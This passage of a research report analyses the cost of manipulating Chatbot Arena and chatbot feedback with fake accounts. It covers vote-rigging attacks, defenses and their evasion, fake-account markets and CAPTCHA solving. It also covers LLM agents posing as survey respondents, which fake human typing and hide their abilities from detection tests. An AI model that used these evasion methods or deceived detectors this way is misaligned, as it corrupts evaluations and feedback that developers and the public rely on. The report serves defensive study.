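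Min and colleagues call every battle the attacker acts on a "vote", so their votes correspond to Huang's battles. In an idealized test where the attacker knew all the models' names, 5,000 votes raised six lower-ranked models by five places on average, while voting only for the target gained at most one place. With 50,000 votes, the gains were 21 or 22 places, compared with 12 or 13 from voting only for the target. Min and colleagues claim in their abstract that only hundreds of votes can improve a model's ranking. The average gain in the 5,000-vote test works out to about a thousand votes per place, so hundreds may be enough to gain one place where ratings are close together.

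The attack had much less effect near the top of the leaderboard, which gets most of the publicity. With 20,000 votes, GPT-4o rose from third to second under one version of the attack and stayed third under the other. GPT-4o mini stayed fourth under both. Across 22 models, including these, the average gain was about two places.

The attack still worked when the team made conditions harder. When the target never appeared in a battle, it still gained five or six places from 20,000 votes. When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the target gained four to six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes that the attacker could not see reduced the gain by about one place. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a real classifier, the attack raised the target by five places on average when it used past records and by about three when it used public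 ratings.

### The cost formula

Huang and colleagues give the price of an attack as

cost = ⌈*N* / *m*⌉ × *c*(account) + *N* × *c*(action) + *c*(detector).

*N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number one account can take, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *c*(account) is the price of an account, *c*(action) is the price of one action, and *c*(detector) is the one-off cost of the classifier that identifies the target. The first term is the earlier formula for poisoned ratings, with *m* in place of *k*.

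The detector cost at most $440. For each of 200 prompts, the attacker collects 50 answers of up to 512 tokens from each of 30 models. At the highest prices the team paid, this costs about $0.13 for each of 10 commercial models and $0.05 for each of 20 open ones, or about $2.20 per prompt. Without defenses, the attacker needs only one free account and actions cost almost nothing, so the whole attack also costs at most about $440.

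Each defense raises one of the terms. The table applies each defense separately to the move from fifth place to first. The account price, the limit and the CAPTCHA price are invented for illustration.

| Defense | Term it raises | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $440 |
| Login ($1 per account) and a limit of 10 battles per account | Accounts | $21,040, for 20,600 accounts |
| A CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) for every battle, at $0.001 | Actions | $646 |
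| A new prompt for every battle, at $2.20 | Actions | About $453,000 |

Requiring login helps only if each account is also limited, because otherwise an attacker needs to buy just one account, however expensive it is. The limit in turn depends on login, because otherwise new identities are free. Huang's attacker needs 20,600 accounts if the limit counts battles, but only 313 if it counts votes. The choice makes no difference against an attacker who votes in every battle.

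Limiting votes and requiring login would also burden honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the vote limit at, for example, the median user's activity, which would restrict up to half of honest users. The average user in their data cast 3.5 votes, so a low limit would spare most people but could exclude the enthusiasts who vote most. Requiring login may also change who votes and what they ask, because visitors would no longer be anonymous.

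The unique-prompt rule is by far the most expensive for the attacker, but the $2.20 figure is based on using a separate classifier for each prompt. Min and colleagues' classifier worked on prompts it had never seen, so much of that cost could disappear. The rule also does little against a developer with a watermark. Arena would also have to count prompts from battles without a vote. Otherwise, the attacker could reuse a prompt until the target appeared, and would need about 3,100 prompts, costing less than $7,000.

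### The test for abnormal voters

Limits on accounts don't distinguish hostile voters from honest ones. Huang and colleagues therefore designed a test that compares each user's votes with what honest users would be likely to do. If a user's votes are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the test multiplies their probabilities under honest voting to get a likelihood *L*, then calculates

*T* = −2 ln *L*.

Unlikely votes make *T* large. The system simulates many honest users and flags this user if fewer than 1% of them have a *T* at least as high.

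In a simplified example, each of ten battles has a favorite that honest voters choose 80% of the time. An honest voter's *T* averages about 10. Someone who votes for the underdog all ten times gets about 32, which an honest voter has about a one in ten million chance of reaching. If Arena tested all 477,322 users in the dataset, the 1% threshold could wrongly flag up to about 4,800 honest ones.

The test caught attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but it failed when they followed the public ranking instead. Honest users' votes produced that ranking, so a voter who copies it looks honest in about 98% of battles. An account with 50 votes would on average cast fewer than one for the target. Copying the ranking does little to weaken the attack. In Min and colleagues' simulations, attackers who voted like ordinary users whenever the target was absent did as well with 20,000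 votes as those who abstained.

Huang and colleagues propose that the operator add random noise to the ratings before publishing them, so that a voter who copies the published ranking deviates from real users' preferences in a known direction. The operator can then divide the probability of a voter's votes under the altered ranking by their probability under the true one. A high ratio suggests that the voter is copying. If both sets of probabilities are right, no other test catches more copiers at the same false alarm rate.

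More noise improves detection but also misplaces more models. Arena's openness is another obstacle, because an attacker with all the votes could calculate the true ranking. Under its older policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under the current policy, it promises only a fraction of the data, which leaves more room for altered ratings but makes outside checks harder. If every account saw a different altered copy, a Sybil attacker could collect many copies and average out the noise.

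Min and colleagues tried this test and two simpler defenses:

- The first suspends a user who gives the same response many times in a row, such as always abstaining. Discarding the next 200 votes after 100 identical responses cut the attack's gain in rank by 80%. An attacker can avoid it by varying the responses.
- Huang's test caught the attack that used past records. When the attacker cast about 20% of the votes as an ordinary user would, detection fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The version that used only public ratings was hard to detect even without this disguise.
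- The third defense ignores who voted and discards any vote against a strong favorite. Spreading votes over many accounts therefore doesn't help the attacker. With the strictest setting, which discarded a win by a model whose predicted chance was below 30%, the attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the loosest.

The third defense also discards honest votes. If a model should win a quarter of its battles against a favorite and the filter removes those wins, the favorite looks better than it is. Cursor's rule for discarding invalid tool calls had a similar side effect.

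Huang and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to completely stop a well-funded attacker, who could hire many real people to cast plausible votes. They measure success by how many hostile votes an account can cast before the system flags it.

### Arena's rules and a disputed attack

Huang and colleagues told the Chatbot Arena team about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on defenses. Three members of that team co-wrote the paper. By the time it was published in 2025, the site had bot protection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and was adding login and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot test. In a note in the paper, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

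The older policy listed Sybil attacks as a concern and described plans for further defenses, including optional login. The current policy covers how models get onto the leaderboard, how the site chooses them for battles and how it shares data, but doesn't mention fake votes. The FAQ invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like. Arena may still enforce limits well above ordinary use, and it has good reason not to publish how its detection works. Outsiders can't tell from these documents which defenses are active.

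At least one person has publicly claimed to have carried out a real attack. Mousterou (2025) noted in January 2025 that the betting site Polymarket was using the Chatbot Arena leaderboard to settle bets on which company had the top AI model. A member of an online machine learning forum claimed to have manipulated the leaderboard and made money on two such markets. Other members put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that a simple script would not get past its protections and that an attacker might not notice the site filtering out the votes. It promised to publish a test showing that the attack fails. Critics on the forum objected that Arena had not said it caught this particular attack. Neither the forum member's claim nor Arena's has been verified.

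The claimed profit is large enough to make the attack worthwhile. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, moving the second-placed model to first place took 45,000 battles. At the invented prices in the table, with $1 accounts limited to 10 battles each, that would cost about $4,900, including the cost of the detector.

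## Market measurements: what a fake account costs

The cost of an attack through many accounts depends largely on the price of each account, and sellers post their prices openly. Most online services check a new account by texting a one-time code to a phone number. A buyer can get past this check by paying a vendor to use a number that receives one code. Vendors run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards (the chips that link a phone to a number) and also use virtual numbers, which have no ordinary phone line.

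*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the first systematic study of this market. The study's Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of a text-message verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Its published averages cover 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

### How the index works

The COTSI team identified 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. Four of these supply the prices at any one time and others stay in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Under the criteria in COTSI's *Methodology*, a vendor should publish its prices and its stock (the number of verifications on offer) where a script can collect them, and its verifications should be about as good as other vendors'.

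The index weights each price *p* by the stock *s* available at that price:

average price = (*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

Suppose one vendor offers 900 verifications at $0.10 and another offers 100 at $2. The average price is $0.29, but someone who needs 500 can buy them all at $0.10. The average can therefore overstate what a careful buyer pays. It may also be too low, since the team left out one of the largest vendors partly because it charged more. The team also suspected some vendors of reselling, so the same phone number may be counted more than once.

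The Jerusalem Post quoted one of the paper's reviewers, Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who considered the method sound. One vendor objected to the label "gray market" and said it operated legally and served testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data.

### Why prices differ between countries and platforms

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a verification |
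|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Turkey | $2.54 |
| Malta | $2.18 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Turkish and Maltese figures come from a news agency report on the study, blue News' *What does a bot army cost?* (2025). A Japanese number costs about 60 times as much as a Russian one, mainly because vendors have more trouble getting Japanese SIM cards, which are expensive and require proof of residence in Japan. In Turkey, SIM cards are cheap, but registration is complicated and links the number to a passport.

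Identity rules don't always have this effect. Malaysia requires proof of identity for every SIM card and has capped prepaid cards at five per person since 2017. Even so, Malaysiakini's *'Verifying' fake accounts via SMS cheaper than your coffee* (2025) put the average price of a Malaysian verification at $0.40 on 23 December 2025, when more than 1.7 million were on offer.

Prices also vary by platform. Over the year of the study, the worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A vendor can generally use a SIM card only once on each platform, but the card works on hundreds of them. Anton Dek explained that vendors recoup the cost of the card from popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from all the others. Once they have recouped it, they can sell codes for rarely requested services for almost nothing. On the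 day of the Malaysian figures, a Discord code cost $0.01 and a WhatsApp code cost $1.42.

The researchers also checked whether prices on eight platforms rose in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but prices on the other six showed no link with elections. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country a phone number comes from, so someone who wants to influence an election needs local numbers. Facebook users can't easily see where another user registered, so a Russian number works as well as an American one.

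Chatbots resemble Facebook in this respect. Other users can't see who rated an answer, so an attacker can buy phone numbers from whichever country is cheapest. Only the company could notice that 2,000 accounts rating answers in English were all registered with numbers from the same distant country.

### From a code to a working account

Opening an account takes more than a phone code. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts tested the rest of the process for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in late 2025 and reported the results in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). They wrote software that bought phone and email verifications and tried to open accounts without human help. It could register on TikTok and YouTube without a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually required one, which a paid service often solved. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately.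 The team could not automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian social network that accepts new users only through its mobile app.

CAPTCHAs add little to the price of an account. Motoyama and colleagues (2010) found in *Re: CAPTCHAs* that the cheapest services that paid people to solve the puzzles charged about $1 per thousand. At that price, solving one puzzle for each of 2,060 registrations would cost about $2, and AI agents that can solve the puzzles may lower the cost further.

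The network address can matter more than the phone number. Some platforms block an address after a failed registration, so a buyer who uses a bad number can lose the address too. SIM farms also sell a way around these blocks by routing a buyer's traffic through mobile networks, which hides its origin.

Many buyers skip these steps and buy finished accounts. The table lists the prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found, along with the share of fake accounts that each platform removed within five weeks. The last column shows the price divided by the share that survived.

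| Platform | Price of an account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Price per surviving account (euro cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 1.0 |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 7.2 |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 14.9 |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 7.5 |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 14.1 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 25.8 |
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | about 1,790 |

The prices come from account markets, while the removal rates come from a different set of about 30,000 accounts, which delivered likes, comments and other engagement the researchers had bought. The last column is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows how misleading a list price can be. An account on X costs less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, yet the two cost about the same after adjusting for removals.

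Instagram accounts sold for far less than $0.10, the index's average price for an Instagram verification, so that average is not a minimum price for an account. Sellers can choose the cheapest numbers, and an account sold for under a cent may not last long.

Accounts that have passed further checks cost more. The NATO researchers bought accounts that were ready to place advertisements, and these were much more expensive than ordinary ones, especially on YouTube. This is the closest public evidence on the price of a trusted account, though an advertising account is not the same as a farmed one. The price of a trusted account determines how much protection trust weights offer. The University of Cambridge describes small vendors who create accounts by hand and farm them, but gives no prices.

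Basic fake accounts have long been cheap. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas and colleagues (2013) followed 27 sellers of Twitter accounts for ten months and found that the accounts sold for a few cents each. With Twitter's help, they disabled 95% of the several million accounts they traced to this market. More than a decade later, an account on the same platform costs about one cent.

### Accounts on AI services

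COTSI covers OpenAI, but the price of an OpenAI phone code is a poor guide to the price of a fake ChatGPT user. OpenAI no longer requires phone verification to open an account or use ChatGPT, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*. It asks for a number only when a customer creates a first API key, the credential that lets a program call its models. OpenAI does not train on API data by default, so the phone check covers the route least useful for submitting poisoned ratings.

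When OpenAI checks phone numbers, it accepts only mobile numbers because it associates landlines and internet-based numbers with fraud (OpenAI, *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice, or other VoIP*). This rules out many of the cheapest virtual numbers.

People sign in to Gemini with a Google account. On 23 December 2025, the index price of a Google and YouTube verification with a Malaysian number was $0.05. YouTube had the highest minimum price for a phone code among the six platforms that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues compared. That price had risen since 2024 but was still a few cents.

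Anthropic has stricter checks. It bans the use of Claude in mainland China and enforces the ban with location blocking, phone verification, credit cards and biometric identity checks. Commsrisk reports that sellers there get past all of these and resell access for less than Anthropic charges. Stricter checks probably still make each account more expensive, but there is no public figure for the increase.

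Free credits can also offset the price of a fake account. *Free tokens for sale* (2026), by the security company Okta, describes a reseller that buys accounts with bonus credits, pools them and sends each customer's requests through one of them. The reseller charges 5% to 15% of the official price. As of July 2026, Amazon's cloud service offered $100 in credits. If the reseller could sell all of that at those rates, each account would bring in $5 to $15, many times the price of a phone code. Okta also found that the reseller had nearly 900 active users and that bots register accounts in bulk to collect such credits, as it reported in *Inside the underground market for AI access*.

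These pools are a poor source of poisoned ratings because their requests go through an API, not a chat window with a thumbs-up button. But their operators compete for phone numbers with people who want fake accounts to rate answers, and the pools give sellers a reason to learn how to get past AI companies' checks.

### The price of 2,060 accounts

In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, an attacker needed 206,000 battles to move a model from fifth place to first on Chatbot Arena. If the site allowed 100 battles per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. The phone codes for those accounts would cost about $536 at the American average of $0.26 each, $165 with Russian numbers, and about $10,200 with Japanese ones. A limit of 10 battles per account would multiply the number of accounts and the costs by ten.

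Vendors hold millions of verifications for the United States, so an order of this size would hardly affect the price. However, some of the codes that the $536 buys will fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. They attributed much of the difference to virtual numbers, which often carry data that identifies them as virtual. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from ordinary customers' numbers.

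If a share *s* of the codes work and the site removes a share *d* of the accounts and discards their votes, the cost becomes

cost = *a* × *N* / (*k* × *s* × (1 − *d*)),

where *a* is the price of a code, *N* is the number of battles and *k* is the limit per account. The table uses the American price and assumes that the buyer pays for failed codes.

| Codes that work | Accounts removed | Codes needed | Cost |
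|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2,060 | $536 |
| 90% | 0% | 2,289 | $595 |
| 21% | 0% | 9,810 | $2,551 |
| 90% | 50.4% (average across the NATO team's seven platforms) | 4,615 | $1,200 |
| 21% | 82% (X) | 54,498 | $14,169 |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic, since it combines the worst vendor for Facebook with the removal rate on X.

The timing of account removal also matters, and sellers of fake social media activity already price this in. Tech Digest's *Fake social media engagement costs as little as $1.40* (2026) cites figures from the security company Surfshark, which put a thousand fake views at $1.40 to $6.70 and a thousand fake comments at $93 to $287. Surfshark's security chief explained that bots can easily produce views, which still count after the platform removes the bots, whereas comments disappear with the account. A hostile vote on Arena is like a comment, because Arena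 can recalculate its ranking without the votes of an account it has caught. A poisoned rating becomes more like a view once a company has trained on it, because deleting the rating does not undo the training.

Labor may well cost more than the accounts. If a person spent 30 seconds on each battle, 206,000 battles would take about 1,700 hours. At a hypothetical wage of $3 an hour, that is about $5,150, nearly ten times the price of the codes. Aging the 2,060 accounts by keeping them active for 12 weeks, at one minute per account per week, would take another 412 hours, or about $1,240 at the same wage. Software can do most of this work, so both figures depend on how well the software can pass for a person.

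### Bans and raids on SIM farms

In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, according to the University of Cambridge. The university wrote in December that the law had yet to take effect, but a blue News report published at the same time described the ban as already in force. The study's data stop in July 2025, so they can't show whether the law changed British prices.

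A Russian law banned people from registering accounts for others, which led vendors to stop selling verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but vendors based in Russia still sell numbers from other countries. A buyer who switched from Russian to British numbers at the average prices would pay $206 for 2,060 codes instead of $165.

Police also raided a SIM farm network on 10 October 2025, in an operation called SIMCARTEL. They seized 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that hold many cards at once) and 40,000 active SIM cards, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) confirms that they arrested seven people and took down five servers. The network offered numbers from more than 80 countries, and fraudsters used it to open almost 50 million fake accounts, according to ITPro's *Europol takes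 down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. That is about 1,250 accounts per active card, which is plausible only if each card served many platforms or the network replaced its cards often.

In a separate operation the same month, Lithuanian police found nearly 200 SIM boxes and about 75,000 SIM cards, according to the Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network*. American authorities had dismantled another SIM farm in September.

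Nobody appears to have published a comparison of prices just before and after these raids. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, whose experiment ran from September to November 2025, found that accounts cost more than in 2024 on every platform. But they compared whole years, and they interpreted the higher prices partly as a sign that platforms were doing more to block new accounts. In December, The Jerusalem Post reported prices of 20 to 30 cents for American numbers and 10 cents or less for British ones. Those prices match the averages from before the raids, but the newspaper may have repeated the study's figures.

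Older evidence suggests that platforms can change the price of fake accounts by changing which phone numbers they accept. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) found that prices for phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30% to 40% as sellers turned to free internet-based numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. Prices stayed low until Google began to penalize verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most. This filtering has limits now that vendors hold so many real mobile numbers. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* warns that blocking known bad numbers and internet-based ones is no longer enough, so a platform that does both may only push buyers toward physical SIM cards, which cost more but work more often.

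## Tests of fake users run by language models, and what they do to the cost

In the earlier example, aging 2,060 accounts by hand cost about $1,240 in labor, more than twice the cost of their phone codes. A language model can now hold the conversations that make an account look used, which may remove much of that cost. Nobody appears to have published a test in which language models ran fake accounts on a commercial chatbot and rated its answers. The closest experiments come from online surveys, where companies also treat each account as one person and want that person's honest opinion.

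### An agent that answers surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that takes surveys without human help. One part reads the page and enters the answers. It pauses for a plausible reading time, moves the mouse as a person would and types one letter at a time, with typos. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. For each survey, the program draws a persona at random, with an age, race, education, income, state and party in roughly the proportions of the US census. The model receives this persona and its own earlier answers, which keeps its answers consistent. The program uses the same prompt, about 500 words long, for every survey.

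Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks, which catch careless people and simple bots, under each of 300 personas. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Some surveys also include tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution or writing a program in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7% of them, hiding what it could do. In one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi. The agent always typed 17, and so did seven of the nine models Westwood compared.

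He then added an instruction to favor one party. The share of personas who preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3% under a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% under a pro-Democratic one. The personas' stated party affiliations barely changed. A fake chatbot user could do something similar by chatting normally about everything except the product or claim it was promoting.

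Very few such respondents can flip a close poll. If a candidate leads by a share *L* in a poll of *n* people, an attacker needs to add slightly more than *L* × *n* supporters of the other candidate. With 1,600 people and a lead of one percentage point, that is 17. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, Westwood found that adding 10 to 52 fake respondents would change who was ahead, and 55 to 97 would put the new leader outside the margin of error. These numbers are small because the race was nearly tied, so they can't be used to estimate how many ratings it takes to change a model.

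Each survey cost about $0.05 in model fees, compared with typical pay of $1.50, so 97 fake responses would cost less than $5. But Westwood produced most of his data by asking the model for answers directly, without the slower part of the agent that types and moves the mouse. He documented the full process separately, and the agent got through survey pages that displayed a reCAPTCHA badge. An attacker would also need accounts with a survey company, which would then have to select them for the poll. The experiment therefore measured whether the answers look human, not how long a fake account would last.

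### Objections and later tests

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform such as Prolific or CloudResearch, which keeps a history of each respondent, checks devices and looks for odd patterns across many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their objection is still a good one, and it matters even more for farmed accounts on a chatbot, which have to look normal for months. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code seems overstated, because he published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them.

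Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 detection tests into one survey. They gave it to 211 people in person, several kinds of AI agent and 893 respondents on seven platforms. Seven tests were useless because the agents passed them or too many real people failed. Of the other five, one looked at typing, two used hidden instructions that only software would read, one set tasks too hard for most people, and one ran reCAPTCHA v3, which scores a visitor's behavior in the background.

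| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Four other platforms | 8.6% to 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks | 41.0% |
| ChatGPT's Atlas agent, with a person helping | 66.7% |
| Agents built by experts who had not seen the tests | 100% |
| Agent built by an expert who had the tests | 0% (reCAPTCHA not attempted) |

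Typing tests alone caught every agent that worked without human help, except the one whose designer had access to the tests. These agents could write convincing answers, but they entered them too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Zhang and colleagues extended Westwood's prompt but apparently did not use his typing software, so their results don't show whether that software would have passed the tests.

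Real people also paste text or look things up, so the failure rates on the platforms don't measure how many respondents were agents. In a pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, according to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*. This problem would be worse on a chatbot, where honest users often paste in code, emails and documents.

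The designer of the agent that escaped detection refined it by running it on the survey repeatedly. The final version took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way, which is right for survey fraud. But someone who poisons ratings expects to profit from the changed model or ranking, and may be willing to pay $6.23 for each fake session.

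The result also suggests that keeping the tests secret is valuable, since knowing them took attackers from always being detected to never being detected. A chatbot company can keep its tests private and change them. An attacker can still learn about the tests from which accounts the company bans, so quietly ignoring suspicious ratings would give away less than closing the accounts.

A study by Prolific found even fewer agents. Its detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In an earlier trial, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in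 the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, who may be more honest than the average account.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey, opened in September 2025, that was expected to draw about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 by the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* counted 1.4 fraudulent records for every valid one in a statewide survey of California families. Looking for duplicate network addresses caught only one in ten of the fraudulent records. Only two methods, both commercial tools, did better than chance, and even together they missed about a quarter. The fraudulent answers also made medical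 care for children look easier to get than it was.

It is harder to tell whether language models were responsible for the fraud. Prolific's researchers found that the responses they flagged were mostly poor, while real chatbots beat humans on nearly every measure of quality, so they concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced many apparent bots to people abroad with little English who take surveys for money, and found people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. Cheap human labor was therefore enough to cause much of this fraud, and agents mostly make it cheaper and improve the answers.

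People are poor at spotting AI-written text by reading it. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which people recognized AI-written texts only 40.45% of the time. A company that asked its staff to read suspicious conversations would probably miss many fake users.

In the best-known field experiment, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments under invented identities in r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. The forum's moderators made this public in April 2025, and Reddit later said that it had detected many of the accounts. The AI accounts took part in human discussions for months, but the researchers decided not to publish their results, so the experiment doesn't provide a reliable detection rate.

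Other warnings go beyond the evidence. In *Science* in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argued that one operator could soon run a swarm of AI accounts that have lasting identities, adapt to a community and make an opinion look widely held. The article is a forecast and does not measure such a swarm. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* argues that cheap agents that can run continuously make mass participation in surveys possible, but it does not measure how often this happens.

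### CAPTCHAs

In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested agents on 20 types of CAPTCHA and found that all of them fell far below the human success rate of 93.3%. Less than a year later, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 always solved a puzzle that asks the user to pick out an animal. The two models also solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, which ask the user to swap two cells to complete a row.

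The most detailed recent test is *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight models on ten types of puzzle under increasingly difficult conditions. The table shows the success rates of the three strongest models.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page cluttered with distractions | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
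| Harder versions of five puzzle types | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Right answer and a plausible record of clicks and drags (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The last row shows the largest drop for Opus 4.6. On the same eight types of puzzle, it found the right answer 88% of the time when only the answer counted. As in the survey tests, the agent's answers were usually good, but the way it entered them revealed that it was an agent. These were simulated puzzles, though, and newer models have come out since.

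Failing a puzzle also adds little to an attacker's costs if the site allows another try. If a model solves a type of puzzle with probability *p*, its chance of success within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.6, the chance of success within three tries is 94%. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined this formula with the prices of model calls. For GPT-5, the easier puzzles cost less than $0.10 per success. Six types, which required precise clicking, counting or matching, cost 10 to 100 times as much.

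Attackers can also keep paying people to solve the puzzles. Wang and colleagues put the price at about 0.5 to 2 cents a puzzle, so a model that costs several cents may not save anything. Human solvers also limit how much better puzzles can help. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the animal puzzle to require counting and exact clicks, the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to 0%. Liu and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle that held agents to single-digit success rates, while people in a small study solved them easily. But an attacker can still pay a person two cents to solve one, so even a puzzle that no model can solve would add only about $2 to the price of 100 accounts.

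Fraudsters also adapt to fixed checks. *Equitable spam detection and prevention in a community-engaged public health survey* describes fraudulent respondents who learned to get past both reCAPTCHA and a question meant to screen them out.

### What 5,200 conversations cost

Suppose an attacker has each of 100 farmed accounts hold two short conversations a week for six months. That makes 100 × 2 × 26 = 5,200 conversations. At two minutes each, a person would need about 173 hours, which costs $520 at the hypothetical wage of $3 an hour used earlier.

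A model's cost depends on how much text it reads and writes. In this example, the fake user sends three short messages and then decides on a rating. Before each step, the model rereads a description of its persona and the conversation so far. If each answer it receives is about 400 tokens long, it reads roughly 5,000 tokens and writes 200 per conversation. Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, a conversation costs $0.006 and all 5,200 conversations cost about $31.

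| Who or what holds the conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost of 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| A person, two minutes at $3 an hour | $0.10 | $520 |
| A small model, with a simple script to type | $0.006 | $31 |
| An agent at Westwood's cost for a whole survey | $0.05 | $260 |
| An agent as careful as the one that passed Zhang's tests | $1.52 | about $7,900 |

The last row scales the $6.23 survey down from 8.2 minutes of human time to two. This rough guess suggests that a fake user is cheap only when nobody checks how it types. An agent built to pass such checks could cost about 15 times as much as the person it replaces. That cost could fall quickly, since the agent's designer was trying to avoid detection and had little reason to save money.

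These prices change the effect of trust weights. The 52 conversations in each established account cost $5.20 in human labor or about $0.31 in tokens. If a new account costs $0.26, the average price of an American phone code, an established one costs $5.46 with human labor and $0.57 with a model. With the earlier trust weight of 0.1, ten new accounts count as much as one established account.

- With human labor, the attacker would rather buy ten new accounts for $2.60 than pay $5.46 for an established one. The trust weight has made the attack ten times as expensive.
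- With a cheap model, the attacker buys the established account for $0.57. The trust weight has only about doubled the cost.
- If the company checks typing well enough to require the careful agent, an established account costs about $79, and ten new accounts are again the cheaper choice.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the poisoned conversations. It still shows that trust scores based on activity or plausible conversation are much less useful now that a person doesn't have to produce either. Account age has lost somewhat less of its value, because a model can't shorten a six-month wait. But an attacker can create a stock of accounts early and use them for several campaigns.

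Using a language model doesn't reduce the attacker's other costs. The attacker still needs a phone number where the service asks for one, as well as network addresses and devices that don't link the accounts to each other. Subscription fees are the largest of these costs. If a service gave full weight only to feedback from subscribers paying a hypothetical $20 a month, 100 accounts would cost $2,000 for one month. Six months would cost $12,000, nearly 400 times the price of the tokens.

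### What fake users have in common

If one person runs 100 accounts through one model, the accounts also share that model's biases. In a Prolific study, a model played 996 individuals, and their answers converged on stereotypes. The resulting distribution of answers had about three times the error of one that the model estimated directly, without playing anyone, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Similarly, none of the personas that Westwood's agent played ever agreed with either of two statements on a scale that measures a desire for chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. A group of such accounts may therefore look too uniform even if each one looks normal.

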